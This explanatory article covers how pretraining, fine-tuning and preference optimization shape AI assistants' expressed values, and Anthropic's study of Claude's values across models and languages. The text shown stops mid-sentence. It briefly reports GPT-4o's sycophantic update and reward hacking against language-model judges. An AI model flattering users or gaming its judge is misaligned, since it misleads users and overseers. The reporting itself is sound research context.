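# Whether an AI assistant's expressed values depend on its training or on the language of the prompt

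## Expressed values, training stages and prompt language

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write an answer by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and drawing from those probabilities. Many questions people ask them have no single right answer, so answering means putting some considerations ahead of others. These priorities vary systematically between models, and can vary within a single model when the user writes in another language. Developers train an assistant in several stages, and researchers disagree about which stage produces the differences and how much the language of the prompt adds.

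Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for feedback on a business plan for a bakery. One answer praises the concept, calls the owner's local knowledge an asset and suggests a next step. Another points out that the revenue forecast assumes full sales from the first month and asks for evidence. Both answers are competent and could be free of false statements, but they may lead to different decisions about the lease. They could come from two models with different training, or from one model working in two languages. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a study of conversations with the company's Claude models, raises the case of the same plan submitted in Hindi and in Russian. One model could also give both answers to the same prompt, since assistants draw their answers partly at random. A difference therefore needs a cause in the training or the language only if it persists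 over many answers.

### What counts as an expressed value

Expressed values are the priorities and stances visible in an assistant's answers, such as warmth, accuracy or support for a policy. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a value as any consideration about what is good or important that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. This includes values that an answer implies without naming them. If a user complains that a job does not fit, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role gives weight to personal agency, while one that presents the mismatch as a chance to learn new skills gives weight to professional growth.

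In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use a definition of values that is narrower and easier to measure. They ask a model many questions on a topic such as immigration and classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The model's value on that topic is the average probability of each stance. A hypothetical model might have averages of 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose. If further training changes those numbers, the model's expressed values have drifted.

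An assistant can say, when asked, that honest criticism matters more than encouragement, and then flatter a bakery owner's plan. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with their choices among 14,800 actions across 12 cultures and 11 social topics, and found substantial mismatches. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared stated values with the dialogue that models wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and found that the gap persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly. A model's answers to a values questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of the feedback the bakery owner will get.

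Tone is harder to separate from priorities. An answer can open with a kind sentence and still tell the owner that the forecast is wrong, so the friendliness doesn't make it less accurate. When kind sentences replace the warning, the priorities have changed as well. Warmth can reflect tone alone or priorities too, which is one reason researchers can dispute what their measurements of it mean.

None of this shows whether an assistant has an inner commitment to the values it expresses. Huang and colleagues judge values from observable patterns in answers and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. In this sense, an assistant whose answers reliably put accuracy first has accuracy as an expressed value, with or without such a commitment.

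### What enters at each stage of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. It picks up the attitudes in that text along with the grammar and facts, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this is a problem with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. The resulting base model has no settled role as an adviser. It might continue the bakery request as a blunt forum reply or a consultant's memo, or simply write more of the plan. The odds depend on the text it learned from, which differs by language. One possibility Anthropic suggests is that professional writing makes up a larger share of the data in some languages than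 in others.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to example requests by raising the probability of each response given its request. OpenAI's outline of its process, quoted in Willison (2025), starts with a pretrained base model, followed by fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses. The model picks up values from what the people or models who wrote those responses considered ideal. If most of the example feedback opens with praise, the model learns to open with praise, even if nobody decided that it should. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that in early work on such data, the labelers were not representative and the text was almost entirely English.

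Example answers are expensive to write, and comparing two answers is easier. So developers often collect comparisons: the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. From these choices they train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices in a definite way:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

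A gap of 1 in reward means that people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. When warm answers score higher, it is because people picked them more often.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the selection of annotators, their pay and their guidelines all shape the reward, and that most studies at the time recruited annotators either only in the United States or there and in Southeast Asia. Annotators also disagreed with each other. In two well-known studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 68% and 72% of the time. Pretraining also has an influence through the reward model, which usually begins as a copy of a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the reward model keeps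 some of that language model's leanings.

Preference optimization then makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the assistant writes new answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step uses no human-written answers. Developers can also combine several reward signals, and how they combine them is a choice about values. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to the model's efforts to please users, which included validating doubts and fuelling anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes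 the company's admission that the changes weakened the primary reward signal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Each training item contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and it is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. SimPO, a simpler method that Bhatia and colleagues also test, drops the comparison with an earlier version of the model and corrects for answer length. With both methods, the model learns from the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. If two answers are equally warm but one has better arithmetic, the pair teaches the model about arithmetic and almost nothing about warmth. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in values between the chosen and rejected answers the value gap.

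*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO needs an additional model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original work, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one of five answers to the bakery request is warm and four are rigorous, with a reward of 1 for warmth and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the warm answer receives +2 and each rigorous one −0.5. A reward of 0.1 instead of 1 would give the same results, because the division cancels the scale. A small but consistent preference in the scoring can therefore influence training as much as a large one. If all five answers earn the same reward, the scores don't move the model toward either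 style.

A simple rule can supply the reward for mathematics, since an answer is right or wrong. No such rule exists for feedback on a business plan, so developers may use another language model as the judge, and its preferences then become training data. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking with judges that scored answers without reasoning first. The trained models received high scores from their own judge but not from a stronger one.

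In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT, DPO and GRPO to train models on controlled mixtures of survey answers. A group's answer is the target to imitate in SFT, the chosen answer in a pair in DPO, and the answer that earns the reward in GRPO. With the mixture fixed, any remaining difference in outcome comes from the training method.

### How reward changes the odds

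Most preference training contains a brake. The assistant gains from high reward but pays for moving away from a reference model, normally the version that came out of SFT. The payment is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training aims to maximize

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution to this problem:

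tuned probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward / β). A large β keeps the assistant near the reference, while a small β makes the probabilities depend mostly on the reward.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Say the reference model gives the bakery owner a warm answer 20% of the time and a rigorous one 80% of the time, and the reward is higher by 1 for the warm answer. Let p be the warm share after training. The quantity to maximize is

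p − β × [p log(p / 0.2) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.8)]

and setting its slope to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (0.2 / 0.8) × exp(1 / β)

The odds of a warm answer start at 1 to 4, and the reward multiplies them by exp(1 / β). At β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.7 and the warm share becomes about 40%. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the share becomes about 65%, so most answers are warm even though the reward hasn't changed. The table adds a second reference model that starts at 50%.

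| Penalty weight β | Warm share after training, from 20% | Warm share after training, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 62% |
| 1 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 98% |

Two assistants can go through identical preference training at β = 1 and still end 33 percentage points apart because they differed before it. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the updated belief. On this interpretation, a strong tendency in the reference model persists after tuning if the reward against it is weak.

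DPO comes from solving the same formula for the reward. At β = 1 in the example, the logarithm of the ratio of tuned to reference probability is 0.70 for the warm answer and −0.30 for the rigorous one. The difference is 1, which equals the reward gap. Z cancels out of any such difference, so Rafailov and colleagues could fit the assistant to human choices without a reward model.

The formula describes the best possible end point, which a real training run may never reach. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, so even a slight preference for warmth in the reward would eliminate the rigorous reply. The penalty slows the movement towards a faulty reward but does not correct the reward. The experiments with judge models used a penalty weight of zero by default, and adding weights between 0.001 and 0.1 did not stop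 the reward hacking.

GRPO also departs from the formula, although it usually includes a KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that GRPO converges to a policy that scales the reference probabilities by a different function, which depends on how an answer's reward compares with the rest of its group. For questions with two possible answers, they conclude that at a common default KL weight of 0.04, the result may reflect mostly the reward and little of the reference model's own balance between the answers.

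The prompt's language can also affect this calculation. Every probability and reward in the formula is conditional on the prompt, and a request in Hindi is a different prompt from the same request in Russian. The reference model might give warm answers 50% of the time in one language and 20% in the other, and the finished assistant would then differ between the languages even if the rewards were identical. Or the reference model might give warm answers equally often in both, while the reward model scores warmth differently in one language because it had few comparisons to learn from. The bakery owner could not tell these cases apart from the assistant's answers alone.

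### How researchers measure expressed values

Researchers measure a model's expressed values in three main ways. The first is to ask it survey questions with fixed options. Liu and colleagues count how often the model's choice matches the majority answer of one demographic group or of another. The second is to classify the stance of its free answers. Bhatia and colleagues ask a model 550 questions, collect five replies to each, and have another language model classify every reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. The third is to label real conversations. Huang and colleagues use a language model to read 308,210 exchanges between users and an assistant and name the values that the assistant's replies show.

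Survey answers are the easiest to score but the least similar to the bakery request. Real conversations are the most similar, but the users and their requests differ from one assistant to another.

### The competing explanations

One explanation is that the example answers in supervised fine-tuning set an assistant's expressed values, and later training mostly leaves them unchanged. Another is that feedback matters more, meaning the people, reward models and rules whose scores decide which answers become more common. A third is that the differences come from pretraining and may persist through everything developers do afterwards. The prompt language may also have a separate effect, if writing in Hindi or Russian makes the same model draw on different text, different conversational norms or less training. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) calls a model a polyglot if it gives the same answer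 in every language and a multitude if its answers differ between languages.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A warm reply in Hindi might come partly from the Hindi text in pretraining and partly from a reward model trained mainly on English comparisons, and the same reward model could have barely changed the Russian reply.

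## How Claude's expressed values differ by model and by language

The most detailed record of differences in Claude's expressed values is a comparison of three Claude models in 20 languages, which Anthropic published in July 2026 and based on about 310,000 real conversations. The values differed both by model and by language. The differences between models are small in any single conversation, and Anthropic does not know what causes the model or language differences.

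### The list of values behind the study

The comparison builds on *Values in the Wild*, which Huang and colleagues first released in April 2025. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A language model removed those in which the replies were mainly factual, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values in the remaining 44% with names such as "patient autonomy" or "historical accuracy". Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

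This produced 3,307 distinct values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of occurrences. Comparing two models value by value would mean thousands of comparisons, most of them based on only a few conversations.

The values Claude expressed also depended heavily on what people asked. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Claude also responded to users' own values, often expressing "authenticity" when they did, but "honesty" and "ethical integrity" when they expressed "deception". A model that gets many relationship questions will therefore seem to value boundaries more than another model, even if both would answer each question the same way. A fair comparison between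 models or languages has to account for differences in what users ask and what values they express.

### How Anthropic built the four axes

Anthropic merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones, then drew 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026. Anthropic sampled equally from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, which gave roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

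For every conversation, Sonnet 4.6 marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the assistant's replies, about 105 million judgements in all. The same process recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Anthropic used those records to control for differences in what people asked and how they asked it. Suppose, for example, that every Claude model expresses encouragement in 60% of conversations about relationships and 20% of conversations about code. A model with half its conversations about relationships and half about code would express encouragement in 40% of them overall. A model with a tenth about relationships and the rest about code would express it in 24%. This gap comes entirely from what users asked about, and it disappears when conversations of the same kind are compared.

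Finally, Anthropic used dimensionality reduction, which replaces many measurements with a few by finding which ones rise and fall together. Replies labeled "warm" were often also labeled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". A single number on an axis from warmth to rigor can therefore summarize much of that pattern. Anthropic kept four such axes.

| Axis | Values that count most at the first end | Values that count most at the second end |
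|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | responsible communication, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. rigor | positive framing, warmth, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. brevity | nuance, depth and substance, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance |
| Candor vs. execution | intellectual honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization, action orientation |

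The names are convenient labels, and some fit loosely. "Efficiency" counts towards rigor, though many readers would expect it under brevity. "Transparency" is among the main values for both rigor and candor, and "respect for preferences" is among the main values for both deference and brevity.

A position on an axis shows the balance between two groups of values. Feedback on the bakery plan falls on the warm side if it is labelled "encouragement" and "positive framing", and on the opposite side if it is labelled "accuracy" and "rigor". Feedback with all four labels, or none of them, falls near the middle. A shift towards warmth could therefore mean more encouragement, less attention to accuracy, or both.

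The two ends of an axis are not always opposites. The Decoder reports that on the first two axes, deferential replies were usually less cautious and warm replies were usually less rigorous. But a single conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

### Differences between the models

Anthropic averaged the positions of each model's conversations on each axis. It reports these averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual conversations spread around the average. Zero is the mean of the whole sample.

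| Model | Deference vs. caution | Warmth vs. rigor | Depth vs. brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigor | 0.08 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | towards rigor, no figure given | 0.23 towards depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

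Sonnet 4.6 more often jokes with users, affirms their ideas and comforts them without judgment. Opus 4.7 more often challenges false assumptions, warns of risks the user didn't ask about, criticizes the user's work frankly and admits its own errors. Opus 4.6 gets to the point and keeps to what the user asked. Given the bakery plan, Opus 4.7 would therefore be the most likely of the three to bring up the revenue forecast unprompted, and Sonnet 4.6 the most likely to praise the concept.

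Both Opus models appear to lean more towards rigor than Sonnet 4.6, but the ranking between the two is uncertain. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans furthest towards rigor. However, the three models contributed equal shares of the sample, so their averages on any axis should sum to about zero, as they do for deference and depth. On the warmth axis, this would put Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.07 towards rigor, slightly behind Opus 4.6.

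On two of the axes, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ almost as much as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 do. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the average moved by 0.33 standard deviations towards caution and 0.31 towards depth. Opus 4.6 is closer to Sonnet 4.6 than to Opus 4.7 on both axes, so a shared product name is evidently a poor guide to expressed values.

Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that the profiles match people's impressions. Claude.ai users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, Anthropic's staff had described it as comparatively transparent and humble, and the company had called Sonnet 4.6 warm at launch. The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The users' comments are stronger evidence because most users had no part in designing the models, but such comments are still anecdotal.

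### What 0.2 standard deviations means for one conversation

A 0.2 standard deviation shift in a model's average position on an axis makes very little difference to individual conversations. If positions follow a bell curve, half of all conversations fall on each side of the overall mean, and the shift changes that split to 58 to 42 for the model. Anyone guessing which model wrote a reply from its position on that axis would be wrong almost as often as right.

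The widest gap in the table, 0.38 standard deviations, is between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution. By the same calculation, about 59% of Opus 4.7's conversations are more cautious than the overall mean, against 44% of Sonnet 4.6's. If one conversation were picked at random from each model, Opus 4.7's would be the more cautious about 61% of the time. Differences among the three models account for only about 3% of the variation on this axis. Anthropic likewise calls the model differences small relative to the variation across conversations.

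Small differences between models' averages matter more at the extremes. If positions followed a bell curve, about 2% of all conversations would lie more than two standard deviations towards caution, where a user might find the warnings excessive. The share would be 3.9% for Opus 4.7 and 1.6% for Sonnet 4.6, so such conversations would be more than twice as common with Opus 4.7. The bell curve is an approximation, since the positions come from yes-or-no labels, and it is least reliable at the extremes.

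Someone who held 100 comparable conversations with each model would have a more than 99% chance of finding Opus 4.7 more cautious on average. Regular users can therefore form an accurate impression of a model's character even though no single reply reveals it.

Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of this size. With around 100,000 conversations per model, random variation would move an average by only about 0.003 standard deviations. With around 15,000 per language, it would still move an average by less than 0.01. Samples this large can detect differences that no user would notice, so a detectable difference between two languages is not necessarily important.

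### Differences between the languages

Anthropic used the same method to compare the 20 languages. They differ most on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution.

Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, through polite language, humor, playfulness, and affirmation of the person's ideas and work. It leans furthest towards rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenges assumptions, corrects details and asks for evidence. It leans furthest towards candor in Dutch, where it more readily admits its errors, and towards execution in Indonesian. On the two axes that vary less, Claude shows the most deference in Arabic and the most caution in English, and it leans towards depth in English and brevity in Arabic.

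Claude's expressed values in English and Arabic fall on opposite sides of all four axes. In English, Claude leans toward caution, rigor, depth and candor, as Opus 4.7 does. In Arabic, it leans toward deference, warmth and brevity, as Sonnet 4.6 does. Switching from Arabic to English shifts these values in a similar direction to switching from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7, though not necessarily by the same amount.

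The differences between models only partly resemble the differences between languages. Of the three axes with published figures, the models differ most on deference versus caution and depth versus brevity, the two on which the languages differ least. If one property, such as the amount of training in honest criticism, caused both sets of differences, the two patterns should be more alike. The mismatch is a modest reason to suspect that the causes are at least partly separate.

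Anthropic's written account ranks the languages but does not quantify the gaps between them, so it gives no basis for saying that the bakery owner would notice the difference between Hindi and Russian in one reply.

All these positions are relative to the sample average. When Claude leans towards warmth in Arabic, its Arabic replies are warmer than that average, but they don't necessarily contain more warmth than rigor. The average is somewhat artificial, because each language makes up 5% of the sample however many people use it. The model figures are also averages over the 20 languages, so the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could be wider or narrower in English alone than the table shows.

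### How far the measurements can be trusted

The four axes account for about 15% of the variation in Claude's values, which according to The Decoder means 15% of what remained after controlling for task, topic and user values. If the 339 labels were unrelated to each other and equally variable, any four axes would account for only about 1%, so these axes reflect real structure in the labels. But they do not account for the other 85%, so two models with identical profiles could still differ in, say, how much they value tradition or privacy, if those values vary independently of the four axes. Similar profiles are therefore weak evidence that two models express the same values, while different profiles are better evidence that they don't.

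Another problem is that Sonnet 4.6 labelled the conversations and was also one of the three models under study. If it overrated warmth equally in every conversation, the averages would all rise but the differences between them would stay the same. The comparison fails only if its errors differ by model or language, for example if it labels ordinary Hindi courtesies as special warmth.

Anthropic checked for this by reviewing labels manually and by testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation keeps the content the same, so any change in the labels comes from the judge or the translation and not from the assistant's behaviour. According to The Decoder, the company still does not rule out language-dependent bias. The test covers fewer than half of the 20 languages. A translated conversation may also keep the manners of the original, so that a reply translated from English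 into Hindi lacks the courtesies Claude would have used if it had written in Hindi. The test could then miss the judge's misreading of those courtesies, which is the error that matters most for the finding about warmth.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) covers Anthropic Insights, a system in which Claude reads conversations and answers researchers' questions about them. The July study appears to have used this system. Anthropic tells researchers to read Claude's descriptions as interpretations, not as an objective measure. It also warns that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if the question requires one, even with almost no evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude infers that a user dislikes running because the user asked for book recommendations.

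The July study reduces this risk by letting Claude mark any value as absent. The risk is greater for the lists of typical behaviours, such as Sonnet 4.6's playfulness or Opus 4.7's unprompted warnings, because they come from short descriptions that Claude wrote whenever it found a value. The lists illustrate the averages well but add little independent support for them.

Nobody assigned users to a model or a language at random, which is the most important weakness for drawing conclusions about cause. People chose Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 for their own reasons, and those who write to Claude in Hindi differ from those who write in Russian in more than language. The controls remove differences in task, topic and the values users express only as far as Claude's labels record them. For example, a nervous beginner and an accountant with 20 years of experience might bring the same task and express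 the same values, but a good adviser would answer them differently. Anthropic lists age, profession, region and subtler cues in tone and style as possible further influences.

Controlling for the user's values could also hide part of a real difference, because users react to what an assistant writes. If a warm reply from Claude leads someone to write more warmly in the next message, the control would attribute that warmth to the user, even though some of it originated with Claude. The published results don't show whether this effect is large or whether it outweighs the influences that the controls miss.

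Sending the same prompts to every model in every language would be a cleaner test because users' choices would not affect the comparison, but it would be less realistic than using actual conversations.

The three models are also no longer Anthropic's newest. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers two later ones, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it ranks which prominent people, companies and countries each model favours, based on thousands of forced choices between pairs. These rankings don't correspond to any of the four axes, so they can't show whether Fable 5 is warmer than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not appear to have published a four-axis profile of a later model. The May 2026 profiles are a poor basis for predicting Opus 4.7's successors, given how much Opus 4.7 differed from Opus 4.6.

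### What Anthropic says about the causes

Anthropic writes of the differences between languages, "We don't yet know which properties of our training data drive these differences." It offers two possible explanations, that some languages have far less data than others and that the kinds of text differ between them. It also does not know how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be adapting suitably to each language's conversational norms, or it may simply match the intended behaviour better in some languages than in others. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to express, does not specify how those values should vary by language.

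Anthropic considers the differences between models likely to come from decisions about character training, the part of post-training meant to shape Claude's manner and priorities, "among other factors". But each Claude model also reflects many other fine-tuning decisions, and the study did not vary any of them separately or compare a model before and after a particular training stage. The shift from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could come from new example answers, a different reward signal, a change in pretraining or some combination, and the averages would look the same in each case.

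Anthropic leaves to future work whether adjusting character training or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) can reliably steer these values, which it would test by measuring the profile again. It also has not measured how the differences affect users' trust, wellbeing or decisions. Anthropic states that Claude's expressed values vary in ways it did not deliberately choose, so even if training decisions produced the differences, at least some of them were side effects.

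## The view that example answers set an assistant's values

Anthropic could not say which part of training made Opus 4.7 more cautious than Opus 4.6. One possible cause is the set of example answers that a model learns to imitate in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers who favour this explanation think SFT gives an assistant its expressed values and later stages of training mostly don't change them.

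There are good reasons to expect example answers to set an assistant's values. An example answer specifies every word of a reply, so it conveys a stance, a tone and a level of detail whether or not its writer intended it to. Preference optimization starts from the model fine-tuned on these examples, usually penalizes moving away from it, and trains only on differences between answers.

### How models took on the stances of their examples

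Bhatia and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring models many times during training. They used Llama 3 base models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Qwen 3 base models with 4 billion and 8 billion. They asked 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate change. The questions came from a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries.

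GPT-4o classified the stance of each reply. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies by hand and found 92% agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 replies. The neutral label covers balanced answers as well as refusals to take a position.

Two numbers summarize each change. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and the end of a training stage. Drift time is the share of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. If the average probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and levels off after 200 of 2,000 updates, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.1.

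Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that an older language model generated, starting from 175 human-written examples. The researchers also classified the stances of the examples in each dataset that were most similar to their test questions. Of these, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat, while 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

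The models moved towards these profiles. On immigration, the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 with WildChat but only 0.01 with Alpaca, which raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The WildChat shift had a drift time of 0.09, or roughly 540 of about 6,000 updates. Other models and topics broadly followed the same pattern, usually with larger changes from WildChat.

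Since the base model and the questions were the same, the choice of dataset must have caused the difference. The mix of stances is the obvious reason, but the datasets also differ in size, subject matter and style, and the experiment did not vary these separately. In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced discussions. The models trained on WildChat were therefore largely learning GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to answer, from a dataset that nobody had built to teach opinions.

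### Why standard preference data changed little

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference optimization with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, which each have about 61,000 pairs of answers. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift".

That description fits some topics but not all. With UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13, but support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Alpaca produced in the smaller Llama, which the paper counts as evidence of SFT's influence. Still, the stances stayed far more stable than under WildChat.

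The researchers attribute this to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They compared the stances of the two answers in each pair and found them nearly the same in most cases. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style, so the pairs provided little training signal to change the models' stances.

This explanation is convincing for stances, but it weakens the case for extending the result to warmth. If chosen and rejected answers differ in tone and length, standard preference data could change how warm or brief an assistant is without changing its position on abortion. Two of Anthropic's four axes, warmth versus rigor and depth versus brevity, concern these qualities, which Bhatia and colleagues did not measure.

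### What happened when the value gap was large

Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap to find out whether the data or the methods had kept the stances stable. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained each model twice, once with the supporting answers labeled as preferred and once with the labels reversed.

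The table gives results for the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance that training favoured.

| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

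PPO barely changed the model's stances after SFT. SimPO shifted them modestly, mostly towards support. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this modest shift to SimPO's fixed target, because the model has little left to learn once the preferred answer leads the rejected one by a set margin. DPO shifted the model's stances a lot. On abortion, it turned a mostly neutral model into a mostly supportive or mostly opposed one, depending on the preference labels.

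Bhatia and colleagues summarize DPO as amplifying stances the model already leans towards and shifting it only partway towards others. The abortion result is an exception, since opposition gained even more than support did. They attribute the partial shifts to DPO's training signal being strongest for answers to which the SFT model already assigns high probability. But DPO does not work that way. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight on a pair depends on how wrongly the model ranks its two answers relative to the reference model, so every pair has the same weight at the start of training.

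A simpler explanation follows from the formula for the best possible end point, in which a given reward multiplies an answer's odds by a fixed factor. If the factor is 10, a stance that starts at 40% ends at 87%, while one that starts at 5% ends at 34% and is still in the minority.

DPO's larger effect may also come partly from its learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was 20 times higher than the rate for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues took these settings from earlier work on each method, which is reasonable practice.

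PPO changed expressed values far more in models that had learned from Alpaca. When opposing answers were preferred, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO, and it moved the model further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. (The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen here, probably by mistake, so the figures may belong to only one of them.) A likely reason is that PPO can reward only answers that the model itself writes. A model that learned from WildChat to avoid taking sides rarely writes an opposing answer, while one that learned from Alpaca to take positions writes more of them for PPO to reward. If so, SFT matters partly because it determines which answers later training can reinforce.

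These experiments support a narrower claim, that an SFT profile lasts when the answer pairs used in later training differ little in values, as in most public preference datasets. The profile does not always last when developers choose pairs that do differ in values, as a company training its assistant's character might. The result also depends on the model's starting point. Liu and colleagues generally began their final training stage with models that had no strong preference, so the stage did not have to change an established profile.

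### The penalty weight in PPO and DPO

Bhatia and colleagues also varied β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. They report that a larger β keeps a PPO-trained model closer to its SFT profile, which agrees with the standard definition. For DPO, however, they write that a smaller β keeps the model closer. That is backwards as a description of the method, because Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the same objective as PPO, and β has the same meaning in both.

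It is still possible for a DPO model with a very small β to stay near its starting point. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains why. The strength of the training signal from one pair is

β / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

where Δ is how far the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, measured in log probability, has grown since training began. At the start Δ is zero, so the strength is β / 2. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore makes the first updates 100 times weaker. The best possible end point is now further away, but the model may barely move towards it before training stops.

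In Kruzhilov's experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the final distance from the reference was largest at β = 0.002. It was smaller at 0.01, as the standard definition predicts, and the model barely changed when β was very small. Bhatia and colleagues may have observed the same effect, but their default β was 0.1, 50 times the value at which Kruzhilov's distance peaked. Kruzhilov also notes that commonly used optimizers partly hide the effect. In any case, a developer who lowers β to protect an SFT profile could easily get more drift.

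### Comparisons with and without the later stages

Small research models may not behave like commercial ones, which go through far more training after pretraining. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore applied Gemini's own supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. The team compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and the rest of Gemini's training.

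The comparison covered four kinds of behaviour:

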